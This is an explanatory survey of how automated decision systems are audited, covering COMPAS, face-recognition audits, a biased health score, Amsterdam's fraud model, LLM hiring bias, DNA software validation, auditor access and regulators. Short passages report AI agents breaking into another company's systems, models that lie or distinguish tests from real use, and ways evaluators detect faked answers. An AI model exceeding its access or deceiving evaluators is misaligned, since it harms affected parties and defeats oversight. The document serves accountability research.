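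ProPublica's error rates could not show how COMPAS affected people's sentences. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the county introduced the score. Judges became much less likely to lock up people with low scores and much more likely to lock up people with high ones. Overall, they confined a smaller share of both Black and white defendants, but the gap between the two groups grew. A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of COMPAS from other changes in the courts. Elsewhere the effects look smaller. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores, most of it American, and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, partly because judges often overrode them.

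### Gender Shades and unequal accuracy

A company can truthfully advertise its software as 94% accurate even if the software fails for one in five members of some group. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) showed this for software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. In April and May 2017, they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. They had only black-box access: they could submit photographs and see the answers.

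Existing collections of test photographs contained too few darker-skinned women. In one US government collection of 500 public figures, they made up 4.4%, or about 22 people. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and very different typical skin colours. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, which the auditors split into two halves, "lighter" and "darker".

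| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Comparing only men with women, or only lighter with darker skin, would have hidden the highest error rates. Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, but it misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women.

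The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than the African ones, so the auditors tested whether photo quality explained the result. They looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistently good and the members' skin colours varied most. Error rates for darker-skinned women were still between 24% and 36%, while no product misclassified more than 2% of lighter-skinned men or of lighter-skinned women. The 2% figure is less certain because only 91 of the South African portraits showed lighter-skinned people, but photo quality is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

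All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's system misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 23%, similar to the named companies' error rates a year earlier.

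This suggests, but does not prove, that companies fix faults when an auditor publicly names the companies responsible. Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not tell how much those companies had improved without being named. The named companies may also have concentrated on the kind of portrait they knew auditors would use.

Amazon replied that the auditors had tested an outdated version of its software, and that guessing a person's sex was a different task from matching a face to a police photograph. The second objection was partly fair. The audit showed that the industry had neglected darker-skinned women, but it did not measure how often police would arrest the wrong person. In June 2020, during protests over police violence in the United States, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product.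 Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed people's sex. Nobody can say how much the audits contributed to these decisions compared with the protests and other campaigns.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

COMPAS and the face software made more mistakes about some groups than others. A system can also do harm because somebody chose the wrong target, even if it predicts that target well for every group.

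US hospitals and insurers used a commercial score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The score predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score at a large teaching hospital, using records of about 6,000 Black patients and 43,500 white ones.

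The score looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar bills. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' health, using diagnoses and test results. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

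The cause was the spending data. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The researchers pointed to obstacles such as transport and time off work, and to mistrust of doctors. Removing race from the data would not have helped, because the formula did not use it. Choosing patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 18% to 47%.

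The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients, got a similar result, and worked with the researchers on a version of the algorithm that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In that version, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score fell by 84%. This experiment does not show how many hospitals later changed how they chose patients.

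An auditor who accepted the developer's definition of success would have passed the score. The researchers found the fault because the hospital had patients' bills and blood tests, and because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

Amsterdam wanted software that would pick out welfare applications for investigation, and it tried to find the software's faults before they hurt anyone. City officials knew about an earlier Dutch scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The city gave reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw unusual access to the project, and they published an account of it in 2025.

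The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious substitutes such as postcodes. It trained the model on the results of past investigations. When staff tested the first version, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. They then gave some of the past cases more weight during training, which largely removed the gap on the old data.

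In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project that November after spending about half a million euros.

The old data covered only people whom someone had already decided to investigate. They may differ from new applicants, so a correction that balances errors in the old data can unbalance them among new applicants. A short pilot also includes few people from each group, so its bias figures are uncertain. But the comparison with caseworkers did not depend on any measure of fairness, and it left the city with little reason to continue.

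A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected to the project from early on. Many of its members thought the city was treating people who needed help as potential cheats. A fairer way of choosing suspects or lower error rates would not have resolved that objection.

### Language models that read job applications

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model, the technology behind chatbots, to judge a CV. Auditors can test these judgments cheaply with thousands of matched pairs of CVs.

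Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race and sex. Earlier tests of this kind had used short, generic instructions and suggested that a warning against discrimination was enough to remove any bias. Karvonen and Marks made the task more like real recruitment by naming the employer, adding a description of its culture from its careers page, and telling the model to accept only the best 10% of candidates.

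With these details, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the warnings no longer removed the gaps. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played any part, so a recruiter reading it would not have noticed the bias. In models whose internal workings they could edit, the researchers found and removed the signals for race and sex, which cut the gaps to below 2.5 points.

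Another study from the same year had partly different results. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models gave women higher scores, as in the other study, but gave Black men lower ones. The two teams used different models, instructions and jobs, any of which could explain the difference.

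An employer therefore can't rely on a published test of a language model unless the test used the same version of the model, similar instructions and similar jobs. The companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently again. Neither study followed real applicants, so neither shows how many people lost an interview in this way.

### DNA software and a standard that was easy to meet

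In all these cases, auditors looked for a fault and found one. But an audit can follow the rules and still leave the main question unanswered, as happened with software that interprets DNA.

A swab from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many, and the software calculates a likelihood ratio for the suspect. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. A large ratio for someone whose DNA is not in the mixture is a false positive, and it could help to convict an innocent person.

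A US laboratory must test such software before using it in casework, which amounts to an internal audit. In 2020 a standards board set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for these tests. One of its purposes, according to the board's fact sheet, is to establish the range of DNA samples on which the software works well enough to use.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) checked five test reports from four laboratories, totaling more than 280 pages, against the standard. All five concerned STRmix, which its makers say 91 US laboratories use. Every report complied when the researchers read ambiguous requirements in the laboratories' favor. But no laboratory used the errors it had found to rule out any type of sample.

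The reports contained many warning signs. In one test by New York City's laboratory, analysts underestimated the number of people in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of these errors caused the software to miss people whose DNA was present. Laboratories in Palm Beach and Maryland avoided the problem by giving the software the true number of people, which no analyst knows in a real case. The Maryland laboratory reported false negative rates of up to 16% and false positive rates of up to 1.3%, and concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had not stated beforehand what rates it would accept. In its report on an earlier version, the New York laboratory described the software's false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

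The tests were often small or easy. Maryland used a single four-person mixture to test whether the software gave consistent answers when run repeatedly on the same sample. In all five audits, the laboratories tested accuracy only on samples from one person, although the standard also treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable. Three of the reports do not make clear whether the laboratories tested mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are common in real cases and more likely to produce false positives. In Colorado, the developer appears to have carried out at least part of the audit, since the laboratory's own memo describes the developer submitting the summary and the data.

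The standard's wording permits all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate of the number of people, but they need not measure how often a wrong estimate leads to a wrong answer. They must perform "sufficient" studies, but the standard does not define "sufficient". It describes the tests as a way to find the software's limitations but does not require anyone to write them down.

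Federal judges in two cases excluded STRmix-type evidence because the sample fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested successfully. If a laboratory sets no limits, a defence lawyer has no such range to cite. The judge in *U.S. v. Anderson* treated compliance with this standard and another set of guidelines as a reason to admit the software's results.

The study has weaknesses. The researchers found only five such reports on STRmix in the public repository, out of probably about 100 in the United States. Three of those reports predate the standard, and only Maryland's includes a claim of compliance, so a stricter assessor might have failed some of the others. Two of the five researchers also frequently testify as expert witnesses in criminal cases. Even so, the standard is public, and anyone can check that it does not require a laboratory to set limits.

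### What the auditors could and could not check

Most of these auditors depended on a record that the software had not produced. ProPublica had arrest records, the hospital had test results, and Amsterdam had its investigators' findings. The DNA laboratories knew whose DNA was in each test sample because they or the developer had prepared it. The auditors of language models needed no such record, since they only tested whether a different name changed the answer. Their method is therefore easier to carry out, but it cannot show whether the models choose good workers.

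Even with good records, a comparison between groups does not show whether a tool is useful. ProPublica measured this separately and found that, given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Northpointe found a figure of 68% in its own study and cited 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. According to *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), a paper on simulating courtroom debates, Dressel and Farid reported in 2018 that COMPAS was no more accurate than a formula with two inputs and did about as well as people with no expertise. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the journal that published the research, Northpointe objected that the researchers had misdescribed the model and had not tested their own formula on an independent sample. But the public argument about COMPAS was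 mostly about race rather than whether the score was worth using.

Error rates also don't show what happens when a person tries to correct a mistake. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was refused parole after an official entered a wrong answer on his COMPAS questionnaire. Rodríguez found the error but could not prove that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. An auditor would have to read case files, or talk to prisoners and their lawyers, to discover that he had no workable way to appeal.

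An audit can include too few people from a small group to show how a system treats them. ProPublica estimated how race affected the chance of a medium or high score after adjusting for age, sex and criminal history. The estimate for Black defendants was fairly precise. But the data included so few Native Americans that their odds of a medium or high score could have been anywhere from slightly lower than those of similar white defendants to 18 times as high. Another year of Broward's records would have helped only a little. For a more precise estimate, an auditor would have had to combine records from many counties or choose places with large Native American populations, much as Buolamwini and Gebru chose their parliaments.

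## How much must an auditor be able to see?

An auditor needs only a large number of a hiring tool's decisions to compare how often it selects men and women. To learn why the tool selects more men, or whether the decisions a company hands over really came from the tool, the auditor usually has to see more. Companies often refuse, and some of their reasons are good. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much auditors gain from more access and found that the gain depended heavily on what the auditors were trying to find out.

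### What each level of access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast black-box access with two other kinds. With white-box access, an auditor can examine everything inside the system and experiment with changing it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the system, such as its training data, documentation and developers' own test results. Many arrangements fall in between. The table breaks down these types of access for a tool that scores CVs.

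| What the auditor sees | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Selection rates; whether a different name changes the decision | How close rejected applicants came |
| Scores | Differences too small to change a decision; the effect of moving the cut-off | How the tool arrives at a score |
| Internal workings | Which information the tool has picked up from a CV | Whether high scorers do the job well |
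| Training data | Whose CVs the tool learned from, and what counted as success | How the finished tool behaves |
| Documents and logs | What the developers tested; what the tool decided about real applicants | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How recruiters use the scores; why managers chose this tool | Whether these accounts are accurate |

Suppose a tool gives two matched CVs 62 and 58 points and advances everyone above 50. An auditor who sees only the decisions would miss the four-point difference. But a gap in scores need not produce a gap in decisions, so *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) treats audits of scores as proxies for audits of decisions. Scores can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. The method in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses the scores it has collected so far to choose which text to submit next. This matters when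 the company controls how many queries an auditor can make. Stanford HAI, a university institute, notes that AI companies can restrict the accounts researchers need and that many block certain requests.

Many modern systems are neural networks, which calculate an answer in layers, each turning the previous layer's numbers into new ones. An auditor who can read these numbers can look for information the system should not be using. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' political views. Test conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If nobody can tell from the chatbot's internal numbers whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is much stronger evidence that its answers don't depend on the user's politics. An auditor could search a hiring tool for an applicant's sex in the same way, although finding it there would not prove that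 the tool used it.

A company's documents are sometimes more useful to an auditor than access to the system itself. US hospitals used a health score that predicted cost rather than illness, and one sentence saying so could save an auditor a great deal of testing. But the company writes these documents itself, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that an auditor with only black-box access cannot verify what a company reports about its system, which may behave differently from the description.

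An auditor can find some faults only by combining several kinds of access. An auditor would have needed both Glenn Rodríguez's file and the COMPAS formula to find out whether the wrong answer on his questionnaire had changed his score. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that nobody sees everything. A company's own teams know the technology best, while outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that may never appear in a controlled test.

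### Trade secrets, privacy and security

The model that ranks applicants may be a vendor's main asset, and an auditor who has studied it could take what they learned to a competitor. Logs and training data contain personal details of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor. A leaked copy of one of the most powerful AI models could also put the public at risk, because anyone who obtained it could misuse it.

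Casper and colleagues reply that other industries have already dealt with similar risks. They suggest three kinds of protection:

- The company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers and return the results, so that the model never leaves the building. The auditor can develop the analysis beforehand on a mock model with mock data.
- Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.
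- Contracts and laws can punish leaks and forbid conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But the protections have gaps. Some results would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests. Casper and colleagues also doubt that companies could hold visiting auditors to the rules as firmly as their own staff without help from the law.

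Privacy is harder to protect in an audit for discrimination than in most other audits. The company can remove names and addresses from its records, but the auditor still needs to know each applicant's sex and race.

Auditors also need to keep their tests secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions beforehand. An auditor who runs a test on the company's servers may therefore protect the company's model but reveal the questions to the company.

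Restricting auditors to outputs does not remove the risk either. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to infer features of a model and extract some of its training data. Companies also have a less respectable reason to refuse closer access, which could expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits.

### An experiment with 3,150 small models

Goyal, Cen and Ho built artificial auditors from small neural networks, which they call probes. They varied three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries) and computing power (measured by the size of the probe). Access ranged from the model's decision, to its raw score, to its internal layers. They ran every combination 64 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

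In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between two groups' selection rates. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on invented data, encouraging some to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently. For each model, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, along with the model's responses. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 of the models and tested it on 253 others.

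A larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, and the main obstacle is random variation. By the formula used in the significance test, when both selection rates are near 50%, the typical error is about 10 percentage points with 50 queries from each group and about 2 with 1,000 from each. Counting selections takes hardly any computing power. The probe benefited from being larger because it had to learn from examples how to estimate the gap, so the finding about computing power may not apply to an auditor who only counts.

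For the second task, the researchers trained another 1,500 small models. The probe received a query and a response, and had to classify the response as genuine or as the model's response to a different query. Its score was how often it rated a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing would score 0.50.

With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. This brought the average to about 0.69, so even a probe with access to every layer often made mistakes. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

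The two tasks differ because "rejected" is a believable answer to almost any CV, so the word alone does not show which CV produced it. Internal layers carry more traces of the input, and the first layer probably keeps details that later layers lose, because it works on the input directly. The first task also depends on the answers being real. If they were false, more queries would only give the auditor a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

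In a third task, the probe had to detect when four large language models, with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters, were lying. Access again mattered most, but nearly all the benefit came from a single layer, the one nearest the output. With 3,000 conversations and no internal layers, the probe scored 0.90. With 100 conversations and one layer it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, 0.98. But the average score of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when they were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. For some kinds of lies, more access made the probe worse, perhaps because it had learned details specific to the lies in its training data.

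The first two tasks used tiny models that took five numbers as input, whereas a real hiring tool may read several pages of text. The probes were also trained on more than 1,000 similar models for which the researchers knew the right answers, while someone auditing a real hiring tool has only that tool and no known right answers. Scores in the second task depended on how well the false answers blended in, and in an easier version the raw score was enough for almost perfect detection. The exact figures are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern, which is that auditors need many answers to measure a gap and access to check those answers.

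### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see only the outputs, is not enough. An auditor can try only some of the practically unlimited variety of inputs a system can receive. If 3,000 randomly chosen CVs cause no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 similar CVs would cause one, but still knows little about unusual CVs. Black-box tests also examine the system only as a whole, so if a separate filter hides a model's worst answers, the auditor cannot tell how the model would behave without it. Casper and colleagues also argue that it is hard to work out from outputs what causes a fault, and therefore how to fix it. The earlier study of language models that judged CVs supports this point, since the researchers reduced the bias by editing the models' internal workings.

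The new results support part of this case. Outputs alone were useless for checking whether answers were real, and access to one internal layer helped more than thousands of extra conversations in catching lies. But the results do not show that every audit needs white-box access, since such access made little difference when measuring a gap between groups. Casper and colleagues were thinking largely of rare failures and hidden abilities in advanced AI, which an average cannot capture. The experiment did not test their argument for access to documents and training data.

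Cen (one of the three researchers) and Rohan Alur had argued earlier, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, that black-box access was the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the actual system, works with any technology and is easy to repeat. They also wrote that the results were certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice. The second task shows how much this depends on the auditor receiving the system's real answers.

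Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and computing power together, based on the audit's purpose. Current rules are often vaguer. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). For an audit of a hiring tool, the right to submit 10,000 CVs and check the answers against the company's logs would probably be more useful than a copy of the model.

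### Checking that the evidence is genuine

A system may behave differently when its owner knows about the audit, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that some AI models can themselves distinguish a test from ordinary use. Several safeguards can make auditors harder to mislead.

One option is to test without warning. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses audits in which a company passes if the gap between groups is small enough on the auditor's queries. The result means more if the company cannot tell those queries from everyone else's. An auditor might send invented job applications through an employer's normal website, though this wastes recruiters' time and may break the site's terms of use.

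Auditors can also collect results from real users. Diakopoulos considers data that people donate about their own social media feeds better evidence than data from simulated users. But donors may not be typical, and an auditor cannot give two of them identical histories.

With preserved logs, an auditor can compare the tool's answers with past results, which was not possible with the probe in the second task. Suppose the law requires an employer to keep each applicant's CV and score, and the auditor reruns a random sample of 100 CVs through the version of the tool under audit. If 5% of all the real scores differ from the ones that version gives, the sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% differ, the chance is 63%. The employer could alter the logs, so it helps if someone else holds a copy.

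Penalties give companies a reason not to submit false evidence. If a company would gain €1 million from it and expects a 10% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed €10 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Better checks raise the chance of detection, so smaller fines can be enough.

Cryptography can tie an audit to a particular model without revealing the model. The company publishes a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from all the numbers that make up the model. Changing any of those numbers changes the fingerprint. For each decision, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone verify that the fingerprinted model gave this score to this CV but reveals nothing else about the model. If the company has to supply proofs to real applicants as well as to the auditor, both can confirm that the audited model is the one in use.

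Producing such a proof takes far more computing than making the decision, which is a serious obstacle for large models. The proof also covers only the calculation, so it does not show that the model is fair, that the CV was accurate or that the recruiter considered the score.

### Auditors inside the company

The deepest access usually requires the company's cooperation. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking the companies that build the most advanced AI to give outside evaluators the same access as senior employees who assess risks, including private conversations with staff. On the same day, the AI developer Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded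 evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can watch models develop during training and follow the decisions behind them.

The letter also asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use its models. A firm with these business ties to Anthropic may understand its models well, but it also has more to lose from a damaging report.

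Companies that give evaluators access may also want control over what they publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators publish, although both had publicly promised them editorial independence. Another source said the details a company considers secret can be the same ones readers need to judge a risk. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but does not want to approve whole reports.

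Even auditors who work on site may have limited access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model behind the break-in. OpenAI could remove anything from their report that was not already public.

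The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators inside companies to add to the work of independent researchers, not replace it. For automated decisions, the two could divide the work. Outsiders can measure gaps between groups of applicants without a close relationship with the company, if they can submit enough queries. Evaluators inside the company can check that those answers come from the system that real applicants face. If both publish their results, the public can partly check each against the other.

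## How do regulators and state auditors examine automated decisions?

Regulators can make an organisation show them how its automated decision system works, order it to change the system, and fine it. State audit offices can usually demand government records, but they mostly make recommendations and rely on the legislature to press for action. Both do much of their work by reading documents and interviewing staff. Some of the most detailed examinations so far took place only because the companies agreed to them.

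### Powers that hired auditors lack

If a client refuses to hand over a document, a hired auditor can record the refusal or resign, but cannot force the client to produce it. A regulator often can. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, can issue:

- an information notice, which requires an organisation to answer questions or hand over documents;
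- an assessment notice, which makes it undergo an audit and let the ICO's staff into its premises;
- an enforcement notice, which orders it to change or stop what it is doing;
- a penalty notice, for a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ICO can also search premises if a judge grants a warrant.

Regulators can also use such powers to help other auditors. The ICO and three other UK regulators work together in a forum called the DRCF. The DRCF's *Algorithmic audit* suggests that regulators could secure access for outside auditors, act on the harms those auditors find, and make it easier for the public to report problems.

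### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited companies that develop or supply AI tools for recruitment. Its *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes the audits, from the choice of companies to the follow-up.

The ICO started with suppliers rather than employers. Most suppliers had built a single model for all their customers, so correcting a fault at the supplier could correct it for many employers. The audits covered tools that find candidates, score applications, or assess people through games and interviews. They left out generative AI and tools that use biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews.

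The auditors judged the companies against UK data protection law, which requires organisations to use personal information fairly and accurately and to keep it secure. They examined the same ten areas at each company, including bias, transparency, security and human review, to spot common problems. They read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed technical staff and the people responsible for privacy. The ICO does not list submitting test applications among its main methods, so its findings on bias probably rest largely on the companies' own tests.

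The auditors found that many suppliers did test for bias, often using the four-fifths rule, and adjusted their tools when they found it. But some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. One supplier had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on the tool being "at least better than random". Another company said it kept candidates' profiles for a year, but restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

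Several suppliers guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO concluded that such guesses were not accurate enough for this. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and make their selection rates look more alike. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 175 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.70. The supplier guesses the sex of 20% of each group wrongly, and these people are selected at the same rate as the rest of their group. The supplier then labels 400 women and 100 men as women. The tool selected 140 of those women and 50 of those men, so the selection rate for people labelled as women is 38%. The rate for people labelled as men is 47%. The supplier would report an impact ratio of 0.81, and the tool would pass the four-fifths test.

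Each company received its own report, and the auditors made 296 recommendations in total. The companies accepted 97% of them and partially accepted the rest, though these figures only measure what the companies promised to do. The ICO later checked evidence from companies with serious outstanding problems. It confirmed that they had worked towards carrying out the recommendations, but not that they had fixed the problems.

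The companies had all agreed to be audited, and they gave scores of 9 or more out of 10 when the ICO asked for feedback. Companies may be more candid with a regulator that comes to advise them. But a supplier with more to hide could have declined, and the ICO would then have had to decide whether to compel it. The public report also identifies its case study only as "Organisation A", so someone rejected by that company's tool can't tell from the report that the case study is about that company.

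The ICO then spoke to more than 30 employers, again with their consent, between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired* (2026), describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation". The main finding was that many employers were probably letting software make decisions with no meaningful human involvement, which requires more safeguards than the ICO saw in place. The ICO published draft guidance on such decisions on the same day as the report, 31 March 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026).

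### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checks how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy. In 2021 it drew up a list of basic requirements for government algorithms because the government had none, and in 2022 it tested nine algorithms against the list. Its report, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), explains that the court chose algorithms in current use, looking for those with a large effect on people or businesses and a high risk of misuse. It also wanted a mix of simple and complex algorithms from different parts of government.

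Only three of the nine met all the requirements. One decided whether people were medically fit to drive, one matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and one checked benefit payments.

The most common failing was poor control over access. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so someone could have altered or leaked the data unnoticed. The office responsible for identity data could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the contractors who was responsible for what. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where and when crime was likely.

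The court picked risky algorithms, so its finding that two-thirds were substandard cannot be extended to all Dutch government algorithms. An organisation could also pass by having its algorithm under control, even if some drivers had received the wrong decision.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with the minister's plans (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The court also warned that simply switching an algorithm off carries risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

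### The court's later audits

The court now examines a few algorithms in its yearly audit of government. In February 2025 a junior minister told parliament that the court would examine three that year, as in previous years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). In May 2026 the court called for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use when checking sensitive goods passing through the country (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026).

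That month it also reported on iTrechter, police software that analyses data from sensors such as roadside cameras. The auditors looked at how a team that patrols main roads uses it. Cameras read the number plate of every passing car, and the software compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. When a car fits a profile, officers decide whether to follow up on the match. They must see other suspicious behaviour before they can use their police powers.

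The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers 48 risks, grouped under governance, data and model, privacy, and IT management. The police had most of them wholly or partly under control. A public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile can run for more than a year. But the police had never done the privacy assessment the law requires for such large-scale use of personal data. Their procedure for approving profiles did not consider indirect discrimination, which could arise if innocent behaviour common in one group fit a profile. The software was also out of date, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

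The police did not generally track what came of the software's alerts, so nobody knew how many alerts officers had followed up, or how many of those had uncovered a crime. Without those numbers, an auditor can't calculate the software's precision or tell whether it finds more criminals than experienced officers would on their own. Amsterdam was able to abandon its welfare fraud model because it had made that kind of comparison.

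### A shared guide to auditing machine learning

State auditors have long checked accounts and computer projects, but machine learning was new to most of them. The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK therefore wrote a joint white paper on how to audit it. The paper includes a catalogue of suggested checks. It also includes a tool for turning them into a questionnaire for a particular audit, according to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from Germany's audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof.

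Beckstrom, in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, recommends some questions that would suit any government project, such as whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model once the consultants leave. Auditors should also make more technical checks, such as whether developers tested a model on the data they had used to build it, which would make it seem more accurate than it is. With good enough documentation, an auditor can rebuild the model and see whether it gives the same results. Training other kinds of model on the same task can show whether the agency had a good reason to choose one that is hard to explain.

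The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) explains in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that developers often concentrate on improving a numerical score and neglect fairness or the law. It adds that the officials who will use a model may not tell developers what it needs to do, and that an agency that buys a model may not know how to maintain it.

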